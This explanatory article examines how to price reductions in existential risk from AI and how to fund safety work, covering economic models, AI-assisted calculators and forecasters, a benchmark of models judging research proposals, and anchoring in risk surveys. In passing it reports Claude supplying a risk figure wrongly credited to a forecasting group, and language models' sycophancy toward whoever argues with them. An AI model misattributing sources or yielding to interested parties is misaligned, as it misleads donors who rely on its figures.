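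More effective mitigation doesn't always justify a bigger budget. In Jones's results, the best share of GDP to spend is 7.2% when the effectiveness of mitigation, ξ, is 20%, 15.8% when it is 50%, and 12.5% when it is 80%. Very weak mitigation isn't worth buying, while a little very strong mitigation removes nearly all the risk that money can remove.

The next table uses Jones's curve with a 1% risk, half of it removable, and no discounting. At $10 million for each of 340 million American lives, reducing the risk by one basis point is worth $340 billion.

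| Price of the first basis point | Best total budget | Per year, over ten years | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $41 billion | $4 billion | 0.01% |
| $1 billion | $290 billion | $29 billion | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | $1.8 trillion | $180 billion | 0.6% |
| $100 billion | $6.1 trillion | $610 billion | 2.1% |
| $340 billion or more | Nothing | Nothing | 0% |

On these assumptions, spending 1% of GDP or more is right only if the first basis point costs between about $20 billion and $275 billion. Someone who accepts the forum prices should recommend a much smaller budget than Jones does, though still many times what funders now give. Jones's slides end with the more modest claim that $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. Spending that much would need to remove 0.3 basis points of risk to break even.

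The curve also can't slope upwards, so in the model spending never makes things worse. A commenter in the forum thread *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) asked what Jones had assumed about risk reduction per dollar. The commenter pointed out that many people in the field accuse one another of having increased the risk, and feared that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than good.

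### A budget is not a donation

An optimal budget is the amount at which the last dollar is worth exactly what it costs. In the $1 billion row of the table, the first dollar is worth 340 times its cost and the 290-billionth breaks even. The optimal budget is the point where spending should stop, but a donor needs to know the effect of an additional dollar, which depends on how much others have already spent.

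The model also treats mitigation as a single good with a single price, so a government could adopt Jones's full budget and still waste it on the wrong projects. A donor choosing between a research group and a policy campaign needs to know how much each reduces the risk and whether someone else would have funded it, but the model doesn't include either factor.

### The objection from global health

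Impatient_Longtermist (2025), whose post started the forum thread, calculated that Jones's range of 1% to 8% of GDP meant $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States alone, or 3,000 to 15,000 times the world's spending on AI safety in 2024. (Eight per cent of GDP is actually about $2.3 trillion.) A commenter replied that Jones values a life at $10 million, while charities recommended by GiveWell save one for about $5,000, so the same money would save far more lives, and with much more certainty, if it went to global health.

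The poster agreed but thought Jones was answering a different question. An argument in the terms governments already use for their own citizens may persuade officials who would ignore one about the best use of charity. The commenter had also given reasons to fund AI safety anyway, including future generations and the limits on how much money proven health programmes can absorb.

Both sides can be right, because $10 million is the value placed on a life and $5,000 is the cost of saving one. A donor who could fund either cause should use the price that matches $5,000 per life, which is about $4 billion per basis point. At Jones's baseline of $830 billion per basis point, AI safety costs about 200 times too much. At $1 billion it passes the test, so settling the objection also requires an estimate of effectiveness. The objection applies less to a finance ministry, which doesn't normally choose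 between domestic safety and foreign bed nets.

### Later economic models

Some later papers leave out the mitigation function. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what an ideal planner would pay to remove all the risk. In one of their central cases, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. They conclude that the world is hugely underinvesting in AI safety. But a high value for removing the risk doesn't show that money can remove it, just as people's willingness to pay a great deal to avoid ageing doesn't show that money can stop it.

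Growiec and Prettner split p(doom) into the probabilities that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that it is misaligned, and that, if aligned at first, it can't be corrected later. To their knowledge, nobody has elicited expert estimates of these four probabilities, so they chose illustrative numbers that reproduce well-known people's overall p(doom). They say a planner would pay at least 10% of consumption even on Yann LeCun's very low estimate, for which they set the last two probabilities at 1% each. This is misleading because the calculation starts at the moment AI takes over, when the remaining risk is about 2%. LeCun's overall p(doom) is below 0.01%, because their illustration gives a takeover only a 0.5% chance.

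In an earlier paper, *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that the threat of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. A society might then spend too little even if it knew exactly how effective mitigation was. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions the risk itself, noting that work like Jones's takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans.

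In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this. The regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and keep AI development from falling more than a year behind schedule, but no rule can do both if safety research removes little danger.

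To put numbers on this, Gan uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that estimated a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI development goes at full speed and about 40% under strict safety rules. Gan treats the strict rules as a one-year pause and calculates that, for both estimates to hold, each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later danger. If the true productivity is less than 57% of that, the regulator can't keep both promises. If it is at least 69%, the regulator can keep them by putting all computing power into safety research first, then resuming development at the usual pace.

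This is more informative than an average over wide ranges, because a regulator learns which level of productivity they need evidence for. But the scale still comes from two guesses. If the AI Futures Project had said 60% instead of 40%, the same calculation would give about 3.6% a month, or 42% of Gan's value, and the two promises would be incompatible.

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) takes another approach to the same ignorance. The paper is about whether customers or capability research should give up computing power for safety. He lists several ways safety research might work and looks for the fixed rule with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the loss compared with the best rule for whichever case turns out to be true. Among the cases he tested, committing early loses little unless safety work also makes AI more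 capable.

Other economic models take the productivity of safety work as an input. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies decide whether to race or pause while a safety threshold rises at a given speed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) derives the cost of safety from scaling laws, which describe how the performance of AI models improves with size and data. These laws are based on measurements of how AI models behave, not of the chance of extinction. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses parameter values supplied by language models, as an exploratory exercise.

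## When AI systems supply the numbers

Non-economists now take inputs from language models too. In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania spent about a month working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on a calculator to help choose between a career in AI safety and starting a company to give the profits away. Claude did much of the arithmetic and the search for sources, while the student made most of the judgement calls. This is the career calculator mentioned earlier, which took its figure of 5% per doubling from a forum comment.

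The student wanted a deliberately low estimate that would persuade sceptical friends. The output is the amount someone would have to give GiveWell's charities each year to do as much good as one more early-career safety researcher.

| Input | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Credited to Samotsvety, a forecasting group |
| Working years before AI makes the career moot | 3.6, ending around 2033 | Credited to a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast |
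| Share of the risk removed per doubling of research | 5% | A forum comment |
| Researcher's output, in average researcher-years | 1.7, out of about 15,000 for the field | A 1989 study of Norwegian academics |
| Share of that output nobody else would have produced | 30% | The student's guess |
| People at stake, including future generations | 90 billion | Birth rates, with a 2% risk of extinction per generation from other causes |
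| GiveWell's cost per life saved | $4,000 | GiveWell's published range |

Multiplying these gave $13.6 million for the whole career. The student then allowed for the chance that powerful AI makes a malaria donation less useful, by ending poverty anyway or by killing the saved child a few years later. That reduced the value of a GiveWell donation to about 74% of the unadjusted figure, so matching the career would take $18.4 million in donations, or $5.1 million for each of the 3.6 years.

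With these inputs, the doubling formula values the next researcher's career at $6 million to $7 million, about half the published $13.6 million. The gap would close if the calculator assigns each researcher an average share of the effect of three doublings, instead of the smaller marginal effect. The calculator turned out to have more serious problems than this factor of two.

### A forecaster recognises the group's name

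A member of Samotsvety read the post and found two figures wrongly attributed to the group. Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the risk was 25%, not 0.75%. Its forecast of AI timelines was from January 2023, not January 2026, and the member considered it quite outdated. Several web articles had also cited a January 2026 forecast while linking to the older one, so Claude may have copied that error instead of inventing it.

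Nobody knows where the 0.75% came from. The student couldn't remember, and had probably not double-checked the figure while using Claude to find sources. The post described it as roughly where Samotsvety "would land" given its timelines, which sounds more like an inference than a published estimate. The figure looked reasonable because it fell between the 0.38% given by skilled forecasters in a large tournament and the 3% given by specialists. The spreadsheet listed 22 sources with links, but someone had to open them to find any errors.

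On May 18, 2026, the student added a notice to the post but left the article itself unchanged. The student wrote that other numbers were probably wrong too, given how the error had happened, and now endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Anyone using the calculator was told to enter their own numbers. The forecaster was less critical and thought most of the remaining inputs looked about right. The forecaster's separate estimate was close to the corrected calculator's.

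The result is proportional to the probability of catastrophe, so the effect of the correction is easy to calculate. Each row of the next table changes only the inputs listed in it and keeps all others, including the 2033 date, at their defaults.

| Inputs changed | Matching donation per year |
|---|---|
| None | $5.1 million |
| Catastrophe at 25% | $170 million |
| Catastrophe at 0.38% | $2.6 million |
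| 3% of the risk removed per doubling | $3.1 million |
| Catastrophe at 0.38% and 3% per doubling | $1.6 million |

At 25%, the answer is 33 times as large. A higher risk also means more of the children saved from malaria would die in the catastrophe, so the adjustment to GiveWell's figure should strictly change too, but by less than one percentage point.

The table also shows a second mistake. The student wrote that lowering tractability from 5% to 3% cuts the result to $1 million a year. The correct figure is $3.1 million, which is three fifths of $5.1 million, so finding the error requires no knowledge of AI. Even if the calculation starts from the skilled forecasters' 0.38%, the result is $1.6 million. Lowering tractability alone would give $1 million only at about 1% per doubling.

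One wrong input could have changed a funder's decision. The published $13.6 million is 3,400 lives at $4,000 each. Among 90 billion people, that many lives equals a fall in risk of about 0.04 microdooms. If employing the researcher costs $150,000 a year (an illustrative figure) and every catastrophe counts as existential, the price is $1.4 billion per basis point. With the 25%, it is $43 million. Linch Zhang's range for what funders should pay was $100 million to $1 billion, so the wrong input moved the price from above that range to below it.

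The student had been trying to be conservative, so the error happened not to overturn the conclusion, but it could as easily have done so. Someone using an optimistic figure that Claude had wrongly credited to a respected group would have had no more warning than the student did.

Some objections in the comments had nothing to do with Claude. One commenter pointed out that someone who plans to earn money and donate it could fund AI safety instead of malaria nets, and would then need to give far less than $1 million a year to match the career. The student had chosen GiveWell as a benchmark for people who doubt that AI is dangerous. Another commenter thought the biggest omission was the chance that safety research does harm. The student suggested adding a 10% chance that a doubling raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, which would reduce expected tractability from the default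 5% to 4% and the answer to $4.1 million. The commenter replied that adjusting the model mattered less than having a theory of why past safety work had been harmful and how to avoid repeating the harm.

The student had also argued that rejecting a career in AI safety would require several sceptical beliefs at once. But because the inputs are multiplied together, one extreme belief is enough. A person who could donate $50,000 a year should prefer donating if doubling research removes less than about 0.05% of the risk, whatever they think of the other inputs.

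### Forecasting what a grant would change

While the student asked an AI system to find numbers that other people had produced, FutureSearch asks its system to produce the numbers. It did this for the 18 AI safety projects mentioned in the opening section, forecasting whether outsiders would take up their work. The projects' proposals were open for funding at the end of July 2026, and FutureSearch also forecast the effect of funding only part of each request.

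The estimate has to measure the causal effect of funding, so FutureSearch compares a project's chances of success with and without the money. A donor who only asks how likely a project is to succeed "if I fund it" gets an inflated answer, because choosing to fund it is itself a sign that the project is good.

The forecaster ran 78 searches and read 39 pages per proposal on average, and it never contacted the applicants. FutureSearch wrote a different test of success for each project, and excluded projects such as shared workspaces that didn't suit this kind of test. The last column below is calculated from its forecasts:

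| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Full request | Chance without and with the grant | Points gained per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians in G7 countries other than the US back its campaign | $1 million | 39%, 70% | 31 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16%, 26% | 200 |
| Tarbell Center | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78%, 81% | 18 |
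| Forethought | Two official policy documents use its research as a basis for action | $2.9 million | 12%, 21% | 3 |

FutureSearch sorted its list by total gain, which put ControlAI first, but warned that the order doesn't show which project most deserves money. Dividing each project's gain by the amount it requested puts AI Safety Camp far ahead. Neither order ranks the projects by cost-effectiveness, because 250 parliamentarians and two adopted research outputs may differ enormously in how much they reduce risk.

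The choice of test also affects the gain. Tarbell had a 78% chance of passing without the grant, so money could have added at most 22 percentage points. If the test had required ten citations instead of two, the same grant might have looked much more useful.

To get a price per basis point, a donor also has to judge how much the forecast outcome would reduce existential risk, which the forecaster did not estimate. At $100 million per basis point, $1 million should buy one microdoom. ControlAI's grant adds 31 percentage points to the chance of success, so to meet that price, getting the 250 signatures would have to be worth about 3.2 microdooms. The forum respondents and grantmakers struggled with the same question of value, although a donor may find it easier to think about parliamentarians than about a campaign's general merit.

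The forecasts for partial grants are useful without that extra step. ControlAI's first $250,000 adds 15 points and the remaining $750,000 adds 16, so the early money adds nearly three times as many points per dollar. Two donors considering the same project could use these forecasts to decide how much each should give.

Readers can look for mistakes in the forecaster's published reasons, and FutureSearch asks them to report any they find. After 2028 anyone will be able to check whether each outcome happened, but not whether it would have happened with a different amount of funding. If ControlAI gets its $1 million and succeeds, nobody will learn whether it would have succeeded without the money, which is what the donor wanted to know. FutureSearch also cautions that its system does little to investigate warning signs that barely affect the forecast outcome, even when they ought to stop a donor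 from giving.

### An AI-written price list for charity

Impact List, a website launched in 2026, estimates value per dollar. It ranks 73 philanthropists by the expected number of lives their donations save. Its creator uses AI models to search for each person's donations and to estimate a cost per life for each of 28 causes from existing research. Users can change these costs, which updates the ranking.

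For work that affects the chance of a catastrophe, the main input is the cost of changing that chance by one in a million. A commenter who works at ALLFED, which studies food supply after disasters, gave the site's figure for AI safety as $1.2 million. That equals $120 million per basis point, or about $150 per life saved, counting only people alive today. The commenter thought the figure agreed well with the $2.5 million in ALLFED's own papers, and it is also close to the low end of Zhang's range. But the creator says the models rely heavily on research by effective altruists, so the figure may be based on some of the same estimates that people had been copying from one another.

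The same commenter objected to the site valuing ALLFED as ordinary disaster relief. The site's creator gave the problem to GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable with little guidance and published the transcripts. The commenter thought the models' answers included several good points but left out a relevant estimate, Marie Buhl's $260 million per basis point for a pilot project in food production.

The next version started from $260 million per basis point, based on Buhl's work, and lowered the cost-effectiveness twice. The models estimated that a donation to a resilient-food organisation does a third as much per dollar as Buhl's pilot, which raises the figure to $780 million. They also estimated that the wider category of disaster preparation does half as much per dollar as that donation, which raises it to $1.56 billion. Their output included reasons for both adjustments, such as the lack of direct evidence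 on other kinds of preparation, but the factors of 3 and 2 are guesses. The commenter argued that the first adjustment should go the other way, because ALLFED had received little money and its best opportunities were still unfunded.

The person who caught the errors worked for the charity being scored. A charity's staff know the subject best and have the most patience for arguing about it. But they also have an interest in the answer, and language models tend to give in to whoever is arguing with them (sycophancy). The creator considered letting models process feedback automatically, but decided that charities could exploit the system unless a lot of work went into preventing it. A charity that never reads the site won't correct its score, whether the score is too low or too high.

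The creator thinks the site's biggest problem is winning readers' trust. The site lists its assumptions and the reasons for them, but users can't see the instructions given to the models. Ideas for building trust include letting readers attach notes to individual assumptions and having several models check one another. Cross-checking would probably catch mistakes that only one model makes, but it wouldn't help much with an error that all of them had read on the web, such as the forecast falsely attributed to Samotsvety.

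### Letting an AI draft the model

Squiggle AI, from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, leaves more of the work to the user. The user describes what they want to estimate, and a language model writes a program of 100 to 200 lines in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with ranges. A draft takes up to three minutes and cost 10 to 35 cents at launch, when the tool ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long out of date. Ozzie Gooen, who took part in the experiment on Open Philanthropy's grants and was the tool's main user, found that building a model with it took him 10 to 30 minutes instead of two to three hours.

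The software catches some errors. It runs the program, sends any failure back to the language model, and repeats this until the program works. The language model can then check the results for anything suspicious. These steps don't establish that the inputs are true. One program ran without errors and estimated that smoking gives a teenager $500 to $2,000 a year in social benefits, which Gooen called clearly overconfident. A program containing Samotsvety's supposed 0.75% would also have run without errors.

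The institute tells users not to trust the default ranges or main assumptions, because the ranges are often much too narrow and the drafts leave out important considerations. It recommends generating two to four drafts for each question, since separate runs often reach very different results. Disagreement between drafts shows a donor that the answer is unstable, but agreement is less informative because the same model wrote them all.

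Gooen also noticed that Claude often avoided saying which of several decisions was best, but immediately estimated the impact of each one and ranked them when he asked for that instead. The ranking had no better basis than a direct answer would have had.

### Can models judge safety research?

None of these tools has a known error rate for AI safety, because there are no correct answers to check them against. Researchers can instead test whether models agree with experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers.

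Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about. After they limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained.

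The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs. Researchers from outside the original discussion agreed on an estimated 77%. That estimate compares scores from different people. A stricter comparison, limited to pairs where the same outside researcher scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

Those human figures apply to the easy cases. Here is how often researchers agreed with the ones in the other discussion pair before that filtering, for proposals answering the same question:

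| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Guessing would give 50%. Talking to a colleague helped only people who ended up strongly confident, and overall it didn't make separate pairs agree more with each other. The peer review studies mentioned earlier found much the same. A donor comparing two proposals of similar quality therefore can't expect an expert to do as well as 77%, and an AI model that matched experts perfectly would be matching people who barely agree with each other.

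Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one person didn't know about relevant earlier work. A model could help with both. More careful reading won't settle the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty.

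With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. It was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed at random, the top score would have averaged about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did better than luck. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with longer reasoning, and rose by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both kinds of test. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

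Some of the models' mistakes look avoidable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so anyone using a model this way should ask twice, once in each order. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the research question, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, so a funder using a model to compare applications to the same call might do better to leave out the text of the call.

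In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had talked to one another and the models hadn't. A co-author conceded that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, but expected a good reasoning model to gain more from extra thinking time than from a simulated debate. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and pointed out that the models couldn't search the web. Grantmakers often spend longer than that, and FutureSearch's forecaster certainly does, so the results may understate what both people and models can achieve.

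The test also did not directly measure cost-effectiveness. The researchers scored each proposal's quality, with 5 meaning comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher. A polished proposal on a minor problem could earn a 5 even if it would remove almost no risk.

Even a model that matched the experts on this test could therefore be wrong about how much risk a grant removes. A donor who gets such a figure from an AI system has to check it the way the Samotsvety member did, by tracing each input to its supposed source.

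## What happens when people see a number before they answer

Someone who checks an input against its source can catch a wrong number, but only after seeing it. People who opened the student's calculator saw a 0.75% risk of catastrophe already filled in, and some probably asked themselves only whether it sounded about right. Psychologists have measured this effect, called anchoring, for fifty years, on questions from the height of redwood trees to the chance of nuclear war.

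### How strong the pull is

In a 1974 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then guessed the percentage. The median guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, even though the wheel was obviously unrelated to the question.

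Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a number seen beforehand shifts people's estimates. They had 156 students at the University of California, Berkeley, estimate 15 quantities. One group gave estimates without seeing a number first. The others first said whether the quantity was above or below an anchor, a number that was low or high compared with the first group's estimates.

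anchoring index = (typical answer after the high anchor − typical answer after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The index, which is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if they adopt it, averaged about 0.5. Kahneman gives an example in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Some visitors to a San Francisco museum were asked whether the tallest redwood was above or below 180 feet, and others were asked the same about 1,200 feet. When they then guessed its height, the first group's average was 282 feet and the second's was 844. The guesses differed by 562 feet and the anchors by 1,020, so the index was 562 ÷ 1,020, or 0.55.

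This result held up when other laboratories repeated it, unlike many famous results in psychology. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated 13 experiments, including four of the Berkeley questions, with 6,344 people in 36 samples (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014). The answers of the low-anchor and high-anchor groups differed by about 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, depending on the question, and psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. The researchers told participants something true, such as that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet, so some participants may have sensibly treated the number as a hint.

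Anchors can affect estimates even when nobody could mistake them for hints. *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes an experiment in which people estimated the year Einstein first visited the United States, and absurd anchors such as 1215 had as much effect as plausible ones. It also reports that paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect in Tversky and Kahneman's work. According to the review chapter *Anchoring effect*, people's estimates usually move towards the anchor even when they try to resist it. A note telling users not to trust a calculator's defaults is therefore unlikely to stop the defaults from influencing their estimates.

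### The first sum offered

Anchors also affect what people say they would pay. Economists who use surveys to value wildlife or clean air often begin by naming a sum and asking whether the respondent would pay it. Respondents tend to offer more if the first sum is higher, which economists call starting-point bias. In another experiment Kahneman describes, museum visitors said how much they would give each year to protect 50,000 seabirds from oil spills:

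| Sum in the first question | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| None | $64 |
| $5 | $20 |
| $400 | $143 |

The anchors differed by $395 and the average answers by $123, so the anchoring index, which is the second difference divided by the first, was 0.31. If donors responded the same way when pricing existential risk, first asking them whether a basis point of risk reduction was worth $1 billion instead of $100 million would raise their average answer by about $280 million.

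The evidence is weaker when the first sum is plainly random. In a 2003 study, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price before bidding on ordinary goods. Students with the highest digits bid up to about three times as much as those with the lowest. But in 2012, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found only very weak effects in similar experiments. A price on a funder's website or in a forum thread is different, because readers may reasonably assume that someone has thought about it.

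### Experts and very small probabilities

Expertise gives only limited protection against anchoring. Kahneman describes a study in which estate agents valued a house after reading a booklet with a false asking price. Their anchoring index was 0.41, against 0.48 for business students with no property experience, and the agents insisted that the price hadn't influenced them. In another study, German judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience rolled loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter in a written case. Those who rolled a 3 gave an average sentence of five months, compared with eight months for those who rolled a 9.

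Estate agents and judges have regular practice with house prices and sentences, but hardly anyone has practice estimating the probability of a catastrophe. In the 1980s the psychologist Scott Plous asked some Americans whether the chance of nuclear war was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90% or 99%. He then asked for their own estimates. People who saw the high numbers gave higher estimates, even though most had surely thought about nuclear war before.

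Very small probabilities are also difficult to elicit because asking about them can change the answer. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to forecast rare and distant events, explains that people usually treat a tiny chance as zero but overrate it once someone asks them to consider it. FRI wanted to test whether skilled forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. It also wanted to test whether comparison values, such as the risk of being struck by lightning, would help, although those values would also act as anchors.

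A reader suggested an alternative that needs no comparison values. Respondents would first choose a range, such as between one in 100 and one in 1,000, and then narrow it down. Someone estimating a grant's effect in microdooms could do the same, although the ranges offered could influence them too.

Some forecasters don't seem to distinguish such small numbers from zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of forecasts from a tournament the institute ran in 2022, found that 13 of 161 were no higher than about one in eight trillion. Some were exactly zero, and most of those came from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. A forecast of zero implies that no safety work is worth paying for, though the forecaster may only have meant that the risk was too small to bother with.

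*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a reason to distrust very small figures in particular. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a million but has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, ten of which come from the possible flaw.

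### Percentages against odds

The institute found that question format had a much bigger effect than any reported in the anchoring literature. It asked 912 American college graduates to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

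| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

If safety work removes a fixed share of the risk, the cost of removing each basis point rises in proportion as the estimated risk falls. Work that costs $100 million per basis point under the public's 2% estimate would cost $60 trillion per basis point under its estimate of one in 30 million.

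The low answers are hard to accept as considered beliefs. A one in 15 million chance of extinction from any cause is far below the one in a million that Toby Ord gives for asteroids alone. But the 5% could just as easily come from people picking a whole number that sounds small.

The Forecasting Research Institute introduced the odds format and the examples at the same time, so nobody knows which caused the drop. One reader of its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* thought that people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections. Another thought the long list of improbable events was the more likely cause. To test this, they proposed showing some people the same events as percentages and others odds for likelier events, such as dying in a car accident (1 in 100). An employee of the institute was surprised by the size of the effect but expected experts and experienced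 forecasters to be less susceptible. The first reader replied that even a drop of three or four orders of magnitude among experts would make a massive difference.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on the various risks. According to Rose Hadshar's overview, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally considered another team's reasoning. They could earn money for persuading others.

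The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. By the same reasoning as before, reducing AI risk by a basis point costs about eight times as much under the superforecasters' AI figure as under the experts'.

Few participants changed their minds, although they had spent months looking at one another's numbers. Some blamed the format, describing slow replies in comment threads, hastily written notes and teammates they knew only by username. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later exercise in which 22 people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical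 group at 0.12%.

People with a settled view of AI risk don't seem to be easily anchored by another person's figure. But participants in these exercises were estimating P, the probability of catastrophe, which many of them had argued about for years. Few people have a settled view of T, the share of the risk that safety work removes, so a suggested value such as "5% per doubling" probably influences estimates of T more than a suggested value influences estimates of P.

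More recent surveys also get quite different answers from different questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey from 2023 that gave each researcher one of three wordings:

| Cause of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |

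Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the first of those wordings for the audience of a Harvard event about AI risk. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. Offering ranges instead of a blank box may have raised the answers, but so may the self-selected audience, the slightly different wording, and more than two years of AI progress. Isolating the effect of the format would require randomly assigning formats within one audience.

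### A question about insufficient research

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Instead of asking for the total risk, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been:

- because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research (median 20%, mean 30%)
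- because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended (median 30%, mean 40%)

The question about research comes close to asking for P × T in one step. According to a note, respondents were to compare our future with one in which civilisation made a huge effort, such as 10,000 top researchers working together for 200 years. At an illustrative $200,000 per researcher-year, that effort would cost $400 billion. If it removed 20 percentage points of risk, the median answer, the average price would be $200 million per basis point. But this is an average over the entire imaginary programme, and the next grant could reduce risk far more cheaply or not at all.

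Respondents read the question in different ways. One answered 15% but would have said about 30% if "research" included building the AI. Another gave research the higher of their two figures because such an enormous effort might also find ways to prevent nuclear war and failures of cooperation. Respondents also had to decide what "drastically less" meant. Bensinger would count the loss of a tenth of the future's value, whereas Ord reserves "existential catastrophe" for the loss of most of it.

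Before publishing the results, Bensinger posted the questions and invited readers to predict the answers. One reader predicted a median of 6% and a mean of 14% for the research question, less than half the actual figures. Reading the explanatory note had raised that reader's own estimate from 2.5% to 4%. Bensinger had expected at least 80% of researchers at five organisations to give the research question more than 10%, but only 11 of the 19 who replied did. Because these predictions were on record, the people who made them could not later conclude that they had expected the results all along.

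Another survey from about the same time covered many of the same organisations and got a median of 10% for existential catastrophe from AI. It offered a list of 33 probabilities, 14 of them below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger suggested that having so many small numbers on the list made low answers look normal. He also acknowledged that people who knew his pessimistic views might have given him higher answers, and that more of his respondents worked at MIRI, whose staff gave much higher answers than everyone else.

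### Asking first

Organisers can't stop participants from having read other people's figures, but they can avoid adding a new one before the participants answer. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, does this for groups:

1. Each person privately writes down an estimate, a range and their reasons.
2. An organiser collects the answers and removes the names.
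3. Everyone reads the reasons and sees the other figures.
4. Each person privately revises their estimate or leaves it alone.
5. The organiser records both estimates, combines the revised ones and may repeat the process.

Related protocols differ mainly in how participants talk to each other. In IDEA, the protocol behind the Great Barrier Reef predictions, participants make a private estimate, talk openly, and then make a second private estimate. In SHELF, which statisticians use for medical trials among other things, participants make private estimates and then a facilitator helps the group agree on one distribution.

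*Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation in clinical trials, reports that clinicians may find it easier to estimate a treatment's effect as a difference between two probabilities than as an odds ratio, even when the odds ratio suits the statistical model better. For AI safety, an organiser could similarly ask for the risk with and without a programme, then have software convert the answers into microdooms.

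The order of questions also matters within a single person's answer. People tend to give narrower ranges when they start with a best guess than when they start with the lowest and highest plausible values. Asking for the extremes first may therefore reduce the overconfidence that NunoSempere found in his participants' ranges.

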